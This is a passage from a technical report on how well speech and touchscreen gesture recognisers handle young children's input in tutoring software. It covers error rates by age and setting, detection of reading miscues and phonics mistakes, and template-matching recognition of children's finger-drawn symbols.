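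*Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children* (2025) describes a harsher filter, which discards every clip on which a large Whisper model gets more than half the words wrong. This is a reasonable way to find bad transcripts to leave out of training, and Watanabe did something similar. But when the filter is applied to test recordings, it removes the children whom the recogniser can't understand, so the error rate covers only the rest. If a recogniser gets 10% of the words wrong in eighty clips and 90% wrong in another twenty of the same length, its error rate is 26%. Filtering out those twenty clips lowers the rate to 10%, although the recogniser hasn't changed.

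In Li's test, the overall word error rate of 12.5% mostly reflects eight- to eleven-year-olds, who supplied 12.1 of the 20.3 hours. Giving the four age groups equal weight raises the rate to 16.4%.

Because error rates differ so much by age, Li tested whether adapting the recogniser to each age group would lower them. A shared adapter trained on children of all ages reduced the overall error rate from 23.8% to 12.5%. Adding a separate adapter for each age group reduced it only slightly further, to 12.3%.

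### Background talk in classrooms

Without echoes, sound pressure halves each time the distance from the speaker doubles. If a tablet is 40 cm from one child's mouth and 80 cm from a neighbour's, and both talk equally loudly, the neighbour's voice reaches the microphone at half the pressure, only 6 decibels lower. It is a worse problem than a fan at the same level because it consists of real words at a similar pitch, and a recogniser has no obvious basis for excluding them.

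Echoes also make speech harder to recognise because they blur each sound into the next. When two children talk at once, a recogniser that produces a single stream of text has to transcribe only one of them, mix their words or leave some out.

Pasketti scored classroom recordings separately. Watanabe's final model got about 48% of the words wrong on this noisy test, compared with 19% on the main one. The organisers credit the bonus-prize winner with a 44% improvement over KidWhisper, which would put KidWhisper's error rate at about 86%. They told nchuzhoy that the recordings came from real classrooms and various devices, and that none were in the training data. They declined to describe the recordings further, so the noisy test may differ from the main one in the children's ages and tasks as well as in noise.

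Watanabe's experiments also suggest that training on children's speech does little to help models handle noise. Fine-tuning one version of Parakeet cut its error rate on the main test from 32.0% to 23.5%, but on the classroom recordings only from 56.8% to 56.1%. Switching to Qwen helped more, lowering the classroom error rate to below 50%.

The usual remedy is to add noise to the training recordings. *RealClass* (2025) produces it by building virtual classrooms in a game engine and calculating how sound would echo in them. *SimClass* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the data set, tested a recogniser on two sets of real classroom audio. Training on a limited amount of real classroom speech gave error rates of 21.1% and 32.4%, and adding the simulated speech lowered them to 19.6% and 28.5%. These rates are much lower than 48%, but teachers do most of the talking in many lessons,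 so they may reflect how well the recogniser understands adults more than how well it understands children. Added noise is also not essential, since Shiqi Li won one of Pasketti's noisy-classroom prizes without it.

Older commercial services had the same difficulty. *Challenges and Feasibility of Automatic Speech Recognition for Modeling Student Collaborative Discourse*, from 2022, tested three of them on pupils working in groups. All three had high error rates, mostly from omitted words. Differences between students and between sessions explained less than 5% of the variation in errors. The classroom made recognition hard for nearly everyone, so a school couldn't have solved the problem by identifying a few children whose speech was transcribed badly.

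### Telling one voice from another

A tutor used in a classroom has to match the words it transcribes to the child or adult who said them. This requires speaker diarization, which means working out who spoke when. A typical system cuts the audio into segments, computes a numerical profile of the voice in each, and groups the segments with similar profiles. An adult and a six-year-old usually sound different enough to separate, but two six-year-olds often sound too similar. One-word answers add to the difficulty because they contain very little speech to measure.

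Separating speakers before transcription doesn't always make the transcript more accurate. *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026) ran Whisper on 292 recordings, once on the full audio and once on only the parts that its software had labelled as the teacher. Filtering removed other people's words and reduced substitutions, but it also cut some of the teacher's speech. In English, the teacher's error rate rose from 16.0% to 21.3%, while in German it hardly changed. Teachers speak louder and in longer turns than their pupils, so a filter meant to keep only one child's speech would probably lose more of it.

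Another approach trains one model to both transcribe the words and label the speaker. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) did this with Whisper on two collections of adult–child conversation. The joint model's error rates were 4 to 6 percentage points lower than the best alternative's, for both children and adults. Children's words were still much harder to recognise than adults'.

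Most noise-removal software was trained on adult speech recorded in controlled conditions. In *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood*, Li, Lavechin and colleagues (2025) report that it gave limited benefits on home recordings of small children, and suggest that it may treat an infant's voice as noise. Their review covers children under three, and a six-year-old's speech is much closer to an adult's, so the problem may be milder at school.

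### Commercial services and voice models

Many tutors rely on a commercial speech service or a live voice model, and these have improved quickly for adults. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares dictation services on clear English speech in quiet conditions, where error rates ranged from 3.9% for one setting of Google's Gemini to 13.6% for Deepgram. Services that perform similarly on clear speech can differ widely on whispered speech. Zoom's error rate rose from 7.4% to 34.7% when the English was whispered, nearly all of it from missing words, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-Live rose only from 7.3% to 8.8%.

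Published research from 2026 seems to contain no comparable test on children aged five to eight. *ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It is a benchmark of more than twenty tasks, ranging from detecting heart murmurs to transcribing MyST. Models trained on its data did better than Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on five selected tasks, but Gemini had no training examples for those tasks, and Google has since released newer models. The result shows that child-specific training was still useful, but it doesn't measure how many of a six-year-old's words a current voice model would get right.

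Without such a test, people tend to quote older figures. The Learning Agency's overview gives error rates of 15–21% for children aged about six to ten and up to 35% for those aged four to six. Its age table uses studies from 2020 to 2022, which predate the models most products now use.

### Dialect, home language and speech disorders

Nearly all the evidence on dialect comes from adults. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) reviews a study in which services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft all made more errors for African American speakers than for white speakers. It attributes the gap mainly to training data. A second study it cites, from the Pacific Northwest, found the lowest error rates for white speakers of American English, followed by speakers of African American, Yakama and Chicano English. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African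 American English* (2026) cites work showing that Whisper is more accurate on North American accents than on British and Australian ones, so English schools have reason to be careful with American test results.

The Learning Agency lists one result for children, from 2022: an error rate of about 19% for six- to ten-year-olds who spoke African American or Southern English. It also mentions preliminary findings that the dialect gap is wider among children than among adults. This is plausible because a recogniser must process both an unfamiliar accent and a child's pronunciation, but the evidence is too limited to say how much wider the gap is.

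Children learning English as a second language are even rarer in the data, since most collections record native speakers. ChildVox includes one collection of 250 non-native speakers, half of them children, but uses it to grade pronunciation and fluency and gives no word error rate for it.

Speech disorders raise error rates too. *Evaluating Speech to Text for Children with Speech Impairment* found that Whisper, Wav2Vec 2.0 and a third system made substantial errors on speech affected by conditions such as stuttering, cerebral palsy and hearing loss. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) reports recogniser accuracy as low as 50–60% for dysarthria, the slurred or slow speech that affects up to 78% of children with cerebral palsy. The researchers who trained Whisper to label speakers found higher error rates for autistic children with more severe symptoms.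 At the same severity, error rates were about the same for children aged eight and under as for older ones, so age mattered less than the condition in that group. Pasketti's training data includes clinical speech, which should help its models understand some of these children.

Families who speak a less common language at home have fewer recognisers to choose from. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) describes a reading app in Bambara, a language of Mali. Fine-tuning reduced the word error rate for children under ten from 56% to 29%, still well above the rate for older children. The test included only 93 utterances from children under ten. The developers also tried the app in schools in Bamako, but only with children aged ten or older.

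## Detecting reading and pronunciation mistakes

A recogniser with a low word error rate can still be poor at detecting reading mistakes. If the page has "the cat sat on the mat" and a six-year-old reads "sit" for "sat", the recogniser may well transcribe "sat", because that is the likelier word in the sentence. The transcript then matches the page, and the child gets credit for a word they misread. *ASR In Literacy* (Henkel, Burleigh and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why some developers of reading software think speech recognition is ready and others think it is useless.

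Whisper and similar models learn from audio paired with existing transcripts, most of which leave out "ums", false starts and repeated words. Training penalises every difference from the transcript, so the models learn to leave them out too. They also rely most on the neighbouring words when the sound is unclear, as a beginner's reading often is.

DrivenData's word model has a related weakness. Its training labels give the words a child intended to say, and it's unclear how this applies to misreadings, since a child who misreads a word as "sit" did intend to say "sit". The model's 11% word error rate at ages five to seven therefore doesn't show how many misreadings it would transcribe as spoken.

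### Checking speech against a known target

A transcription model picks its output from everything the child could have said. For some reading tasks, the software already has the right answer and only needs to check whether the child said it. Henkel and colleagues call this kind of software an identification model, and companies often call it speech verification.

Suppose the screen shows "thin" and the child says "fin". The software looks up the expected sounds (*th*, a short *i* and *n*) and works out which stretch of the recording should contain each one. This is called forced alignment because the sounds are fixed in advance and the software estimates only when each one starts and ends. *A Tunable Forced Alignment System Based on Deep Learning* (Kadambi, 2025) lists pronunciation scoring for children among the tasks that depend on it.

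An acoustic model then scores each stretch. If it gives *th* a probability of 0.2 in the first stretch and *f* 0.6, the goodness-of-pronunciation score for *th* is log(0.2 / 0.6), about −1.1. The other two sounds score close to zero. With a cut-off of −1, the software marks the *th* as wrong, but with −1.5 it accepts it.

This calculation doesn't use the surrounding sentence, so it doesn't favour "thin" just because it fits. But somebody has to choose the cut-off, and the method doesn't help when a child stops reading to talk about the picture. It also can't distinguish a child who misread the word from one who says *f* for every *th*. Petscher, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the consistency of a speech verification system with human raters*, give the example of a child who says "wain" for "rain". A human assessor would probably accept it, but software that compares sounds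 might not.

### Lining up a transcript with the page

Many systems for longer passages still begin with an ordinary transcript. The program ignores capitalization and punctuation and lines up the transcript with the printed text, which serves as the reference, as in a word error rate calculation. It then marks each difference as a substituted, omitted or inserted word.

In this invented example, the child misreads "sat" and repeats "on".

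| Printed text | the | cat | sat | on | – | the | mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's words | the | cat | sit | on | on | the | mat |
| Transcript | the | cat | sat | on | – | the | map |
| Program's label | correct | correct | correct | correct | – | correct | substituted |

The child made two miscues, but the program reports only one, in the wrong place. The recogniser corrected both real mistakes in its transcript and transcribed "mat", which the child had read correctly, as "map". Making the recogniser correct more would remove some false alarms like this one, but it would also hide more real mistakes.

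Even a perfect transcript can lead to the wrong label. If a child reads "the cat sat on the mat" as "the cat sat on on mat", a teacher hears a repeated "on" and a skipped "the". A program that chooses the alignment with the fewest changes pairs the extra "on" with the missing "the" and reports a single substitution. Similarly, a child who says "sit, sat" has corrected the mistake, but the program reports an inserted word unless its designers have written a rule for self-corrections.

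### Retelling a story

When a child retells a story or explains an answer, a recogniser that tidies the child's words does little harm, because the teacher wants the meaning and a long answer gives the recogniser plenty of context. Henkel and colleagues think current models already handle such answers well, including for young speakers and varied accents. Recognisers generally have a higher word error rate on storytelling than on reading aloud, but storytelling may still be easier to assess, because a transcript can lose several small words and still show that the child remembered the wolf in the story.

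One Pasketti model transcribed a child's story about "a elephant and a cow" without an error, keeping the child's "a" instead of correcting it to "an". *KIDSPEAK* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse case. A four-year-old boy who was not a native speaker said "because he cracked his egg", and Whisper transcribed this as "because do you grab this egg?" The boy is younger than the children who usually use this technology, and the researchers chose the example to show a failure. But the output is nearly normal English, so software that scores the retelling might treat it as what he said.

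Automatic scores can be close to human ones. Johnson (2023) describes a system that uses features of children's spoken narratives to predict the score a person would give, with about 98% accuracy. It did much better than a fixed program based on the assessment's scoring rules. The 98% is less impressive if most children received the same score, because a system could then be right most of the time by giving everyone that score.

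### Reading a passage aloud

Gao, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts*, tested Whisper on 71 Dutch pupils aged six to thirteen, each reading a story at their own level. Whisper got only 9.4% of the words wrong, but it found 31% of the reading mistakes, and 54% of the mistakes it reported were real. It detected skipped words best (F1 score of 71%) and added words worst (27%). Added words include repeats and false starts, which Whisper's training transcripts tend to leave out.

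Whisper accepts a written prompt and tends to continue in the same style, so the researchers wrote prompts full of invented reading mistakes. They changed "het is zondag" (Dutch for "it is Sunday") to "h het it is zon zondag". The table gives the results in per cent for the large Whisper model they used.

| Set-up | Word error rate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 9.4 | 54 | 31 | 39 |
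| The story, one invented mistake per ten words | 13.1 | 37 | 35 | 36 |
| The story, one invented mistake per word | 11.3 | 50 | 71 | 58 |
| Unrelated text, three invented mistakes per word | 8.1 | 58 | 65 | 61 |
| Unrelated text as above, plus a language model | 5.1 | 76 | 70 | 73 |

With one invented mistake per word of the story, Whisper transcribed less accurately but detected mistakes much better. A developer choosing between recognisers by word error rate alone would have picked plain Whisper over this set-up.

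Unrelated text probably worked best as a prompt because it showed Whisper the style without supplying anything to copy. When the prompt contained the story, Whisper sometimes copied the invented mistakes in it, such as "lekkke" for "lekke". Whisper also sometimes made up text, so the researchers discarded any transcript that was more than 20% longer or 5% shorter than the story and used the one produced without a prompt instead.

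In the last set-up, the language model GPT-4o-mini received two transcripts, one from Whisper and one from a version of Wav2Vec 2.0, which relies more on sound and less on likely wording. When both transcripts were lined up word by word with the printed story, the model found 70% of the mistakes. When it had to rewrite unaligned text, it found 32%, about the same as plain Whisper.

The researchers estimate that children misread about 8% of words. On a 100-word passage with eight mistakes, plain Whisper would find two or three and wrongly flag about two other words. The best set-up would find five or six, also with about two false alarms. Its total of seven or eight would be nearly right, even though it had misjudged several words. That may be accurate enough to track a class's progress over a term, but a tutor that responds to particular words needs to know which ones the child misread.

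These figures may overstate how well the system works for younger children, since the study doesn't separate six-year-olds from thirteen-year-olds. The scoring was also fairly lenient, because a detection counted if it had the right type and position, even if the transcript was wrong about what the child said. But GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a current language model might do better.

### Giving the recogniser the page

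*Prompting Whisper for Improved Verbatim Transcription and End-to-end Miscue Detection* (2025), by Dietz Smith, Yee and two colleagues at Apple, covers children closer to this report's age range. It used more than 124,000 recordings of 367 children aged five to nine reading short English sentences. Transcribers had written down exactly what each child said, including mistakes.

The study includes a baseline program that ignores the recording and outputs the printed sentence. Its word error rate was 6.5%, because the children read most words correctly. Whisper's medium-sized model, used without modification, scored 9.7%. The baseline therefore did better on the usual measure, even though it can never detect a miscue.

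The researchers then fine-tuned Whisper on recordings from about 70% of the children, with and without the printed sentence as a prompt. Including the sentence reduced the medium model's word error rate from 8.9% to 4.0%, and the share of correctly read words it wrongly flagged from 3.8% to 0.8%.

However, the model with the printed sentence missed more misreadings. It caught 51% of substituted words, down from 74%. It also raised far fewer false alarms. Precision isn't in the published results, but the F1 scores imply that it rose from roughly 30% to 60%. This estimate is rough because the published scores are averages over children. The model did better on skipped and added words, catching about 65% of each.

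Untuned Whisper probably detected miscues better than its results suggest. It appeared to mark only 65% of correctly read words as correct, which is hard to reconcile with a word error rate below 10%. Differences in how the two calculations handled spelling or punctuation may have produced many of the apparent mistakes. The comparison between the two fine-tuned models is more reliable.

Another version wrote miscue labels directly into the transcript, so no separate alignment was needed. For the medium model, this worked slightly less well than aligning the transcript afterwards, and the most common error was labelling a substituted word as correct. The researchers also tested their models on CMU Kids, a set of recordings of children aged six to eleven that was not used in training. When given the printed sentence, the medium model found 77% of skipped words in these recordings but only 40%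 of substituted ones.

Both studies put the page's text into the prompt, but only Apple's found that this lowered the word error rate. However, Apple used one clean sentence, while Gao and colleagues used a whole story with mistakes mixed in.

Henkel and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a medium-sized model on 50 to 100 hours of children's speech for low-stakes fluency checks, and say this gets "most of the way". That seems reasonable for counting words read correctly in a minute, but optimistic for responding to individual misreadings. Apple's model still missed half of the substituted words after training on more than 80,000 sentences from the right age group.

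### Reading single words

Single words are harder for a transcription model because they come without context. Reading tests often also include pseudowords, which follow the spelling rules but mean nothing. Pseudowords are useful because a child can't have memorised them, but they are hard to transcribe because the model generally hasn't learned them either.

In 2023, Piton, Hermann and colleagues tested IBM's Watson service on 22 French-speaking Swiss children (average age 7.6) and 26 Italian children (average age 6.9) in *Using Commercial ASR Solutions to Assess Reading Skills in Children*. The children read words and pseudowords aloud. In another task, they heard a word and repeated it without its first sound, so "plage" became "lage". The researchers gave Watson a list of all the prompts and correct answers, which allowed it to recognise even pseudowords.

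Watson could return only words in its vocabulary, which didn't include the children's mistakes. If a child said "champre" for "chambre", Watson might return "chambre" as the closest match. The French word "bille" had a false-acceptance rate of 50%, mainly because children said "bile". Newer recognisers such as Whisper build words from fragments, so they could in principle produce "champre", but their training still makes "chambre" far more likely.

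Piton and colleagues proposed that the recogniser first identify the words and a pronunciation checker then compare the sounds of each accepted word with its target. They also ignored inserted words, as clinicians do, so that a child who corrected a mistake wouldn't lose the mark.

### SoapBox scores and human raters

SoapBox Labs makes speech software for children. Its verification system checks a recording against an expected word, so it should avoid Watson's problem. The system scores the match from 0 to 100, and the customer picks the cut-off. Petscher and colleagues compared these scores with the judgements of trained assessors who sat with 429 American kindergartners, most of them probably five or six years old. Each child sat about 18 inches from an iPad.

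The children named pictures, read single words, and blended word parts they heard into whole words. The table shows results at a cut-off of 50, the most lenient tested. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Rejected answers that were wrong | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pictures | 87% | 86% | 80% | 0.72 |
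| Reading words | 81% | 77% | 56% | 0.51 |
| Blending | 26% | 95% | 43% | 0.16 |

In word reading, the assessor marked 44% of the answers that the software rejected as correct. In blending, the software accepted only 26% of the correct answers. The article's text describes that 26% as the share of wrong answers that the software caught, but that can't be right. Assessors passed 66% of the blends and the software passed 23%, so it must have rejected most of the answers that the assessors accepted.

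With a stricter cut-off of 90, the software caught 97% of misread words but accepted only 52% of those read correctly. The best cut-off also varied by word. Agreement on "after" was perfect at 50 and poor at 90, while the reverse was true for "light". Petscher and colleagues suggest setting a cut-off for each word, but the reported statistics imply that only about 27 children read "after", too few to set one reliably.

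The poor results on blending are surprising, because a child who blends "cup" and "cake" ends up saying one ordinary word, much like a child who names a picture. The researchers attribute the results to children pausing, hesitating and correcting themselves while putting the parts together. They cite an earlier project with 193 children, in which developers trained a system to handle accents and such disfluencies, and its blending scores were comparable to those given by humans. The failure may therefore come from how this software handles hesitant speech, and other target checkers won't necessarily share it.

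The study also compared Black and White children. In blending, assessors passed 74% of White children's answers and 59% of Black children's, while the software passed 25% and 23%. The researchers say the assessors may have been biased. But software that fails most answers will also shrink any real gap between groups, so the narrower gap is weak evidence that the software is fairer.

The preprint *How well can automated speech processing score early elementary student verbal responses* compared more products on similar tasks with American children in kindergarten and first grade. The researchers scored recordings of 100 children for each task with SoapBox, four other pronunciation services and Whisper. Two people also scored the recordings by ear. Every automatic method was far less accurate than these listeners when compared with the scores of the assessor who had been in the room. Poor recordings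 can't be the main reason, because the listeners heard the same audio.

For single words, checking a child's speech against the target word may still be better than transcribing it. In *Examining decoding items using engine transcriptions and scoring in early literacy assessment*, Schultz, Young and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of scoring a child's speech. One judged the speech directly against a rubric, and the other transcribed it first and then applied rules to the transcript. Direct scoring did better in their initial results.

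### Producing single sounds

In phonics lessons, a child may have to say the sound of "th" or split "cat" into three sounds. A speech tutor has almost no context to help it recognize these individual sounds. Training data is also expensive, because experts have to label the sounds and often disagree about what they hear.

*K‑Function* (2025) illustrates why a word recogniser is the wrong tool. If the prompt is "bird", one child may say "bed" and another "p-bird", and recognisers often write "bird" for both. It argues for a separate recogniser that outputs speech sounds. DrivenData's *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Kids* explains one way to train such a model without marking by hand when each sound begins. The model learns the order of the sounds from the audio. Sharma and colleagues instead trained one audio encoder to support both spelled and phonetic transcripts.

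The most relevant pronunciation task in ChildVox, the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, is judging whether a speaker produced a correct American *r* in a single word. The recordings come from 281 speakers aged six to twenty-four, some of them with speech disorders. The best model reached an F1 score of 82%, averaged over correct and incorrect *r*s. On a smaller, balanced test, the best trained model scored 84% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, given no examples, scored 70%. These results are encouraging for a tool that checks one known sound, but they don't show how well it would work with six-year-olds alone.

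In another ChildVox task, models identify where in the mouth a child made the consonants of a word, such as at the lips or the back of the tongue. The best score is 89%, but the task doesn't test mispronunciation because the correct answers come from a pronouncing dictionary. If a child says "tup" for "cup", the correct answer is still based on "cup". A model can therefore score well by recognising the intended word, the same tendency that makes transcription models poor at phonics.

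Grading overall pronunciation was harder. The best model scored 65% when sorting the English pronunciation of Mandarin speakers, half of them adults, into three grades. Open phonetic transcription was harder still. The better of two large audio-language models had a phone error rate of 60% on English items from TinyVox, a collection whose speakers range from babies to eight-year-olds. Much of that difficulty may come from the youngest children.

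Companies are more confident. On its product page *Voice AI for Literacy*, SoapBox Labs advertises "highly accurate scoring data" for letter names and letter sounds. Petscher and colleagues tested neither and used only the software's word-level scores. Their results therefore don't refute the claim, but they are a good reason to ask for item-by-item evidence before relying on it.

### The dispute over phonics assessment

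Henkel and colleagues conclude that general transcription models won't become usable for phonics just by getting bigger. They cite an American data-science competition on recognising words and speech sounds, where strong teams with limited data produced results that were "nowhere near usable". They don't name the competition. Pasketti fits the description, but DrivenData had also run an earlier competition, on scoring literacy screening tests, which Dorne and Glasheen describe in *Meet the Winners of the Goodnight Moon, Hello Early Literacy Screening Challenge*.

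DrivenData is more hopeful. Flasterstein and colleagues call the Pasketti models "usable" as they are, provided that schools and developers test them where they will be used. They suggest that the phonetic model may be good at detecting the mispronunciations that matter in screening for speech problems, even if it gets many other sounds wrong. They also expect the models to be especially useful in literacy assessments where the target text is known.

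The two sides were judging different models. When Henkel and colleagues published on 3 August 2026, DrivenData was still planning to release its retrained models that autumn. If Henkel and colleagues meant Pasketti, they were judging the competition entries, as were Flasterstein and colleagues. DrivenData has since released the retrained phonetic model, which gets about a third of speech sounds wrong for children aged five to seven.

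Part of the disagreement arises because the tools have different jobs. A screening tool can collect evidence from many words and pass doubtful cases to a specialist, while a phonics tutor has to judge one sound and reply at once. An error rate of one in three is too high for the tutor. At that rate, the phonetic model would get all three sounds of "cat" right only about 30% of the time if its errors were independent.

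That estimate is for open transcription, though, and a tutor that has just asked for "cat" could check for the three expected sounds instead. Both sides favour using a known target, and Henkel and colleagues accept that a purpose-built model trained on phonetic transcripts could work. The retrained model may be a good starting point. But phone error rates don't measure how often it would accept a wrong *th* or reject a right one, and the SoapBox results show that a known target doesn't guarantee accurate scores. For now, Henkel and colleagues have the stronger case on phonics tutoring. DrivenData's suggestion about screening is plausible but needs testing on that task.

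## Recognising finger strokes, gestures and body movement

If a tutor repeatedly misrecognises a child's spoken "thirteen", the child could write the number on the screen or point to it instead. However, young children's finger strokes are also harder to recognise than adults'. In tests of single symbols drawn with a finger, a widely used recogniser identified about 64% of five-year-olds' drawings and about 94% of adults'. Far fewer children have taken part in these tests than in tests of speech, and most of the results come from systems built in 2020 or earlier.

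### How a recogniser compares two drawings

In touchscreen research, a gesture is a letter, number, shape or symbol drawn with one finger. It is made of one or more strokes, each lasting from when the finger touches the glass until it lifts. The simplest recognisers store a few example drawings of each symbol, called templates, and match a new drawing to the template it most resembles.

$P, or "dollar P", is the gesture recogniser that researchers have used most with children. Vatavu, Anthony and Wobbrock set out its steps in *$P Point-Cloud Gesture Recognizer Pseudocode*. The program first replaces the child's line with 32 evenly spaced points. It then scales the drawing so that its longer side is one unit long, and centres it. A big 7 in the corner of the screen and a small 7 in the middle therefore end up the same size and in the same position.

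Next, $P pairs the points with those of a template. It takes one point of the drawing, finds the nearest point in the template, rules that point out for later use and moves on, until all 32 have partners. The distance between the two drawings is

distance = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + ... + w₃₂d₃₂, with wₖ = 1 − (k − 1)/32

where dₖ is the gap between the kth pair of points. The first pair counts in full and the last counts for only 1/32, since the last points have to take whatever partners are left. The result depends on which point goes first, so $P tries seven starting points, pairs in both directions and keeps the smallest of the 14 totals. The template with the smallest distance wins.

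$P ignores the order and direction of strokes, so a child can start an 8 at the bottom. It doesn't rotate drawings to match its templates, so it can distinguish a plus from an X. It always returns the symbol whose template is closest, even for a scribble, though the scribble gets a low score. Unless the designer sets a minimum score, the tutor will treat the scribble as an answer.

### Children's drawings and adult viewers

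Most of the evidence comes from one group at the University of Florida. *Characterizing How Interface Complexity Affects Children's Touchscreen Interactions* (Woodward, Shaw and colleagues, 2016) is a study of app design in which 30 children aged five to ten and 30 adults drew on a phone with a four-inch screen. Each person drew 20 symbols six times: five capital letters, five digits, five shapes such as a heart and a diamond, and five signs such as a plus and a tick. They did this in two apps, one plain and one like a game, and recognition did not differ significantly between them.

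With templates from the same child's other drawings, $P recognised 64% of gestures correctly at age five, 79% at six, 90% at seven, 85% at eight, 88% at nine and 95% at ten. *A Survey on Applying Automated Recognition of Touchscreen Stroke Gestures to Children's Input* (Shaw, Ruiz and Anthony, 2020) quotes these figures from the study. For adults, the group's later papers quote both 94% and 96%.

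Only three of the children were five. *Automatic Recognition of Children's Touchscreen Stroke Gestures* (Shaw, 2020), a dissertation on the same drawings, gives a standard deviation of 29 percentage points for that age. Three children scoring 30%, 80% and 82% would produce about that spread and the 64% average, so a single child may have strongly affected the average. The drop between seven and eight is probably also due to the small number of children.

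Some of the drawings were hard for anyone to read. In *Comparing Human and Machine Recognition of Children's Touchscreen Stroke Gestures*, Shaw, Ruiz and Anthony (2017) showed 2,600 drawings by 26 of the children to 131 adults recruited online. The adults picked one of the 20 symbols for each drawing and didn't know that children had made the drawings. A drawing counted as recognised if at least half of its viewers chose the right symbol. By this measure, people recognised 90.6% of the drawings and $P recognised 84.1%. Both figures are higher because 16 of the 26 children were eight or older. For the 17 children aged five to eight, $P recognised about 81%, calculated from the dissertation's results by age.

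The comparison wasn't quite fair to either side. $P had between one and four templates drawn by the same child whose drawing it was judging, while the viewers had never seen that child's writing. But the human score comes from a vote, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. According to the published confusion table, single answers were right about 88% of the time.

The paper gives two figures for how accurately adults recognised five-year-olds' drawings, 75% in one place and 81% in another. A recogniser as good as an adult would therefore get about a fifth to a quarter of these drawings wrong, and would fall short of the 91% accuracy that seven- and eight-year-olds in an earlier handwriting study wanted.

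People and $P also had trouble with different symbols. Viewers identified 97% of the Es, compared with 77% for $P. But they mistook nearly a quarter of the pluses for Xs, probably because children's pluses lean. They also identified only 68% of the diamonds, compared with 85% for $P. A child's wobbly diamond may look like a rectangle to a stranger but still resemble the same child's previous one.

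The right answer in all of these tests was the symbol the child had been asked to draw. One child's 2s looked like 5s, perhaps because the child drew them backwards, and they account for 37 of the 41 times that viewers mistook a 2 for a 5. Mirror writing is common between the ages of three and seven, so a tutor for this age group will often see it. As with speech transcripts, the right answer can be either what the child produced or what the child intended. A maths tutor should accept a backwards 2, while a handwriting tutor should notice it. Templates made from the child's own drawings help the maths tutor but harm the handwriting tutor, because a backwards 2 will closely match the child's other backwards 2s.

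### A child the tutor hasn't met

A newly installed tutor has no drawings from the child using it, so it has to rely on other children's. Shaw tested recognition with and without the child's own drawings. The table gives the percentage of symbols recognised at each age.

| Recogniser | Examples from | Age 5 | Age 6 | Age 7 | Age 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P | the same child | 65 | 79 | 90 | 85 |
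| $P | other children | 57 | 71 | 73 | 75 |
| $P+ | the same child | 69 | 85 | 94 | 93 |
| $P+ | other children | 60 | 77 | 79 | 82 |
| Neural network | other children | 70 | 79 | 85 | 86 |
| GRANDMA | other children | 24 | 51 | 46 | 60 |

$P+, designed for people with low vision, is a looser version of $P that lets several points in one drawing match the same point in another. GRANDMA, from 1991, reduces each drawing to 13 measurements, such as its length and starting angle, instead of comparing points. These measurements evidently vary too much among young children to be of much use.

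Using the child's own drawings as templates raises $P's accuracy by 8 to 17 percentage points. The gain is only 8 points at age five, perhaps because a five-year-old's earlier drawings don't predict the next one well. Collecting the templates also takes time, since a child would have to draw forty digits before the first lesson to provide four templates of each.

Shaw compared thirteen recognisers and found none significantly better than $P. Shaw's dissertation recommends template matchers for most apps because neural networks need more data and expertise. That was sensible advice for a small developer in 2020, but it is now dated. The best network in the comparison used a design from 1990 and was trained on at most a few dozen children's drawings, so its 70% accuracy at age five is a poor guide to what a current network could achieve with a large collection.

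Accuracy was lower still in a small test on a 13-inch tablet, where Shaw trained $P on three other children at a time. It recognised 47% of the symbols drawn by five- and six-year-olds and 58% of those drawn by seven- and eight-year-olds. Much of the drop probably came from training on fewer children, not from the tablet. Accuracy did not differ significantly between finger and pen.

All of these tests presented one symbol at a time. A child who writes 13 produces two, and the tutor has to work out which strokes belong to which digit before it can recognise either. The Florida figures don't include mistakes in grouping strokes. But the Florida tests were harder than some lessons would be, because a tutor that has asked for a number needs to consider only ten symbols, or just one if it is checking a traced 7.

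### Extra marks, gaps and changing shapes

A small stray mark can badly distort a template match. Suppose a child draws a 7 that is 120 pixels wide and 200 tall, then brushes the screen with a knuckle and leaves a 40-pixel line ending 200 pixels to the right of it. About three of the 32 points now fall on the stray line. Worse, the drawing is now 320 pixels wide, and $P scales by the longer side, so the 7 shrinks to about five eighths of its usual size before the comparison and most of its points end up in the wrong place.

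When Shaw removed stray marks by hand, recognition of the affected drawings rose from 61% to 73%. But only about 6% of the drawings by five- and six-year-olds had any. If the gain was the same at that age, removing every stray mark would raise overall accuracy for these children by less than one percentage point. An automatic rule that deleted any stroke shorter than 5% of the total ink helped less than removal by hand. None of the 20 symbols in this test contains a dot, but in classroom writing the rule could delete the dot of an *i* or a decimal point.

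Gaps are much more common. In 48% of drawings by five- and six-year-olds and 47% of those by adults, two strokes that should have met did not. The children's gaps were wider, averaging about 17 pixels against 12 for adults. $P pairs points regardless of which stroke they belong to, so a gap affects recognition only by moving the ends of the lines.

Young children also tend to use more strokes. *Analyzing the Articulation Features of Children's Touchscreen Gestures* (Shaw and Anthony) shows an arrow that a five-year-old drew in six strokes and a ten-year-old drew in one. It also reports that five- and six-year-olds took longer over each drawing than older children, largely because they paused between strokes. $P ignores time, but the tutor that uses it has to decide when the child has finished. If the tutor doesn't wait long enough, $P receives an incomplete drawing. Speech tutors have the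 same problem when a child pauses halfway through an answer.

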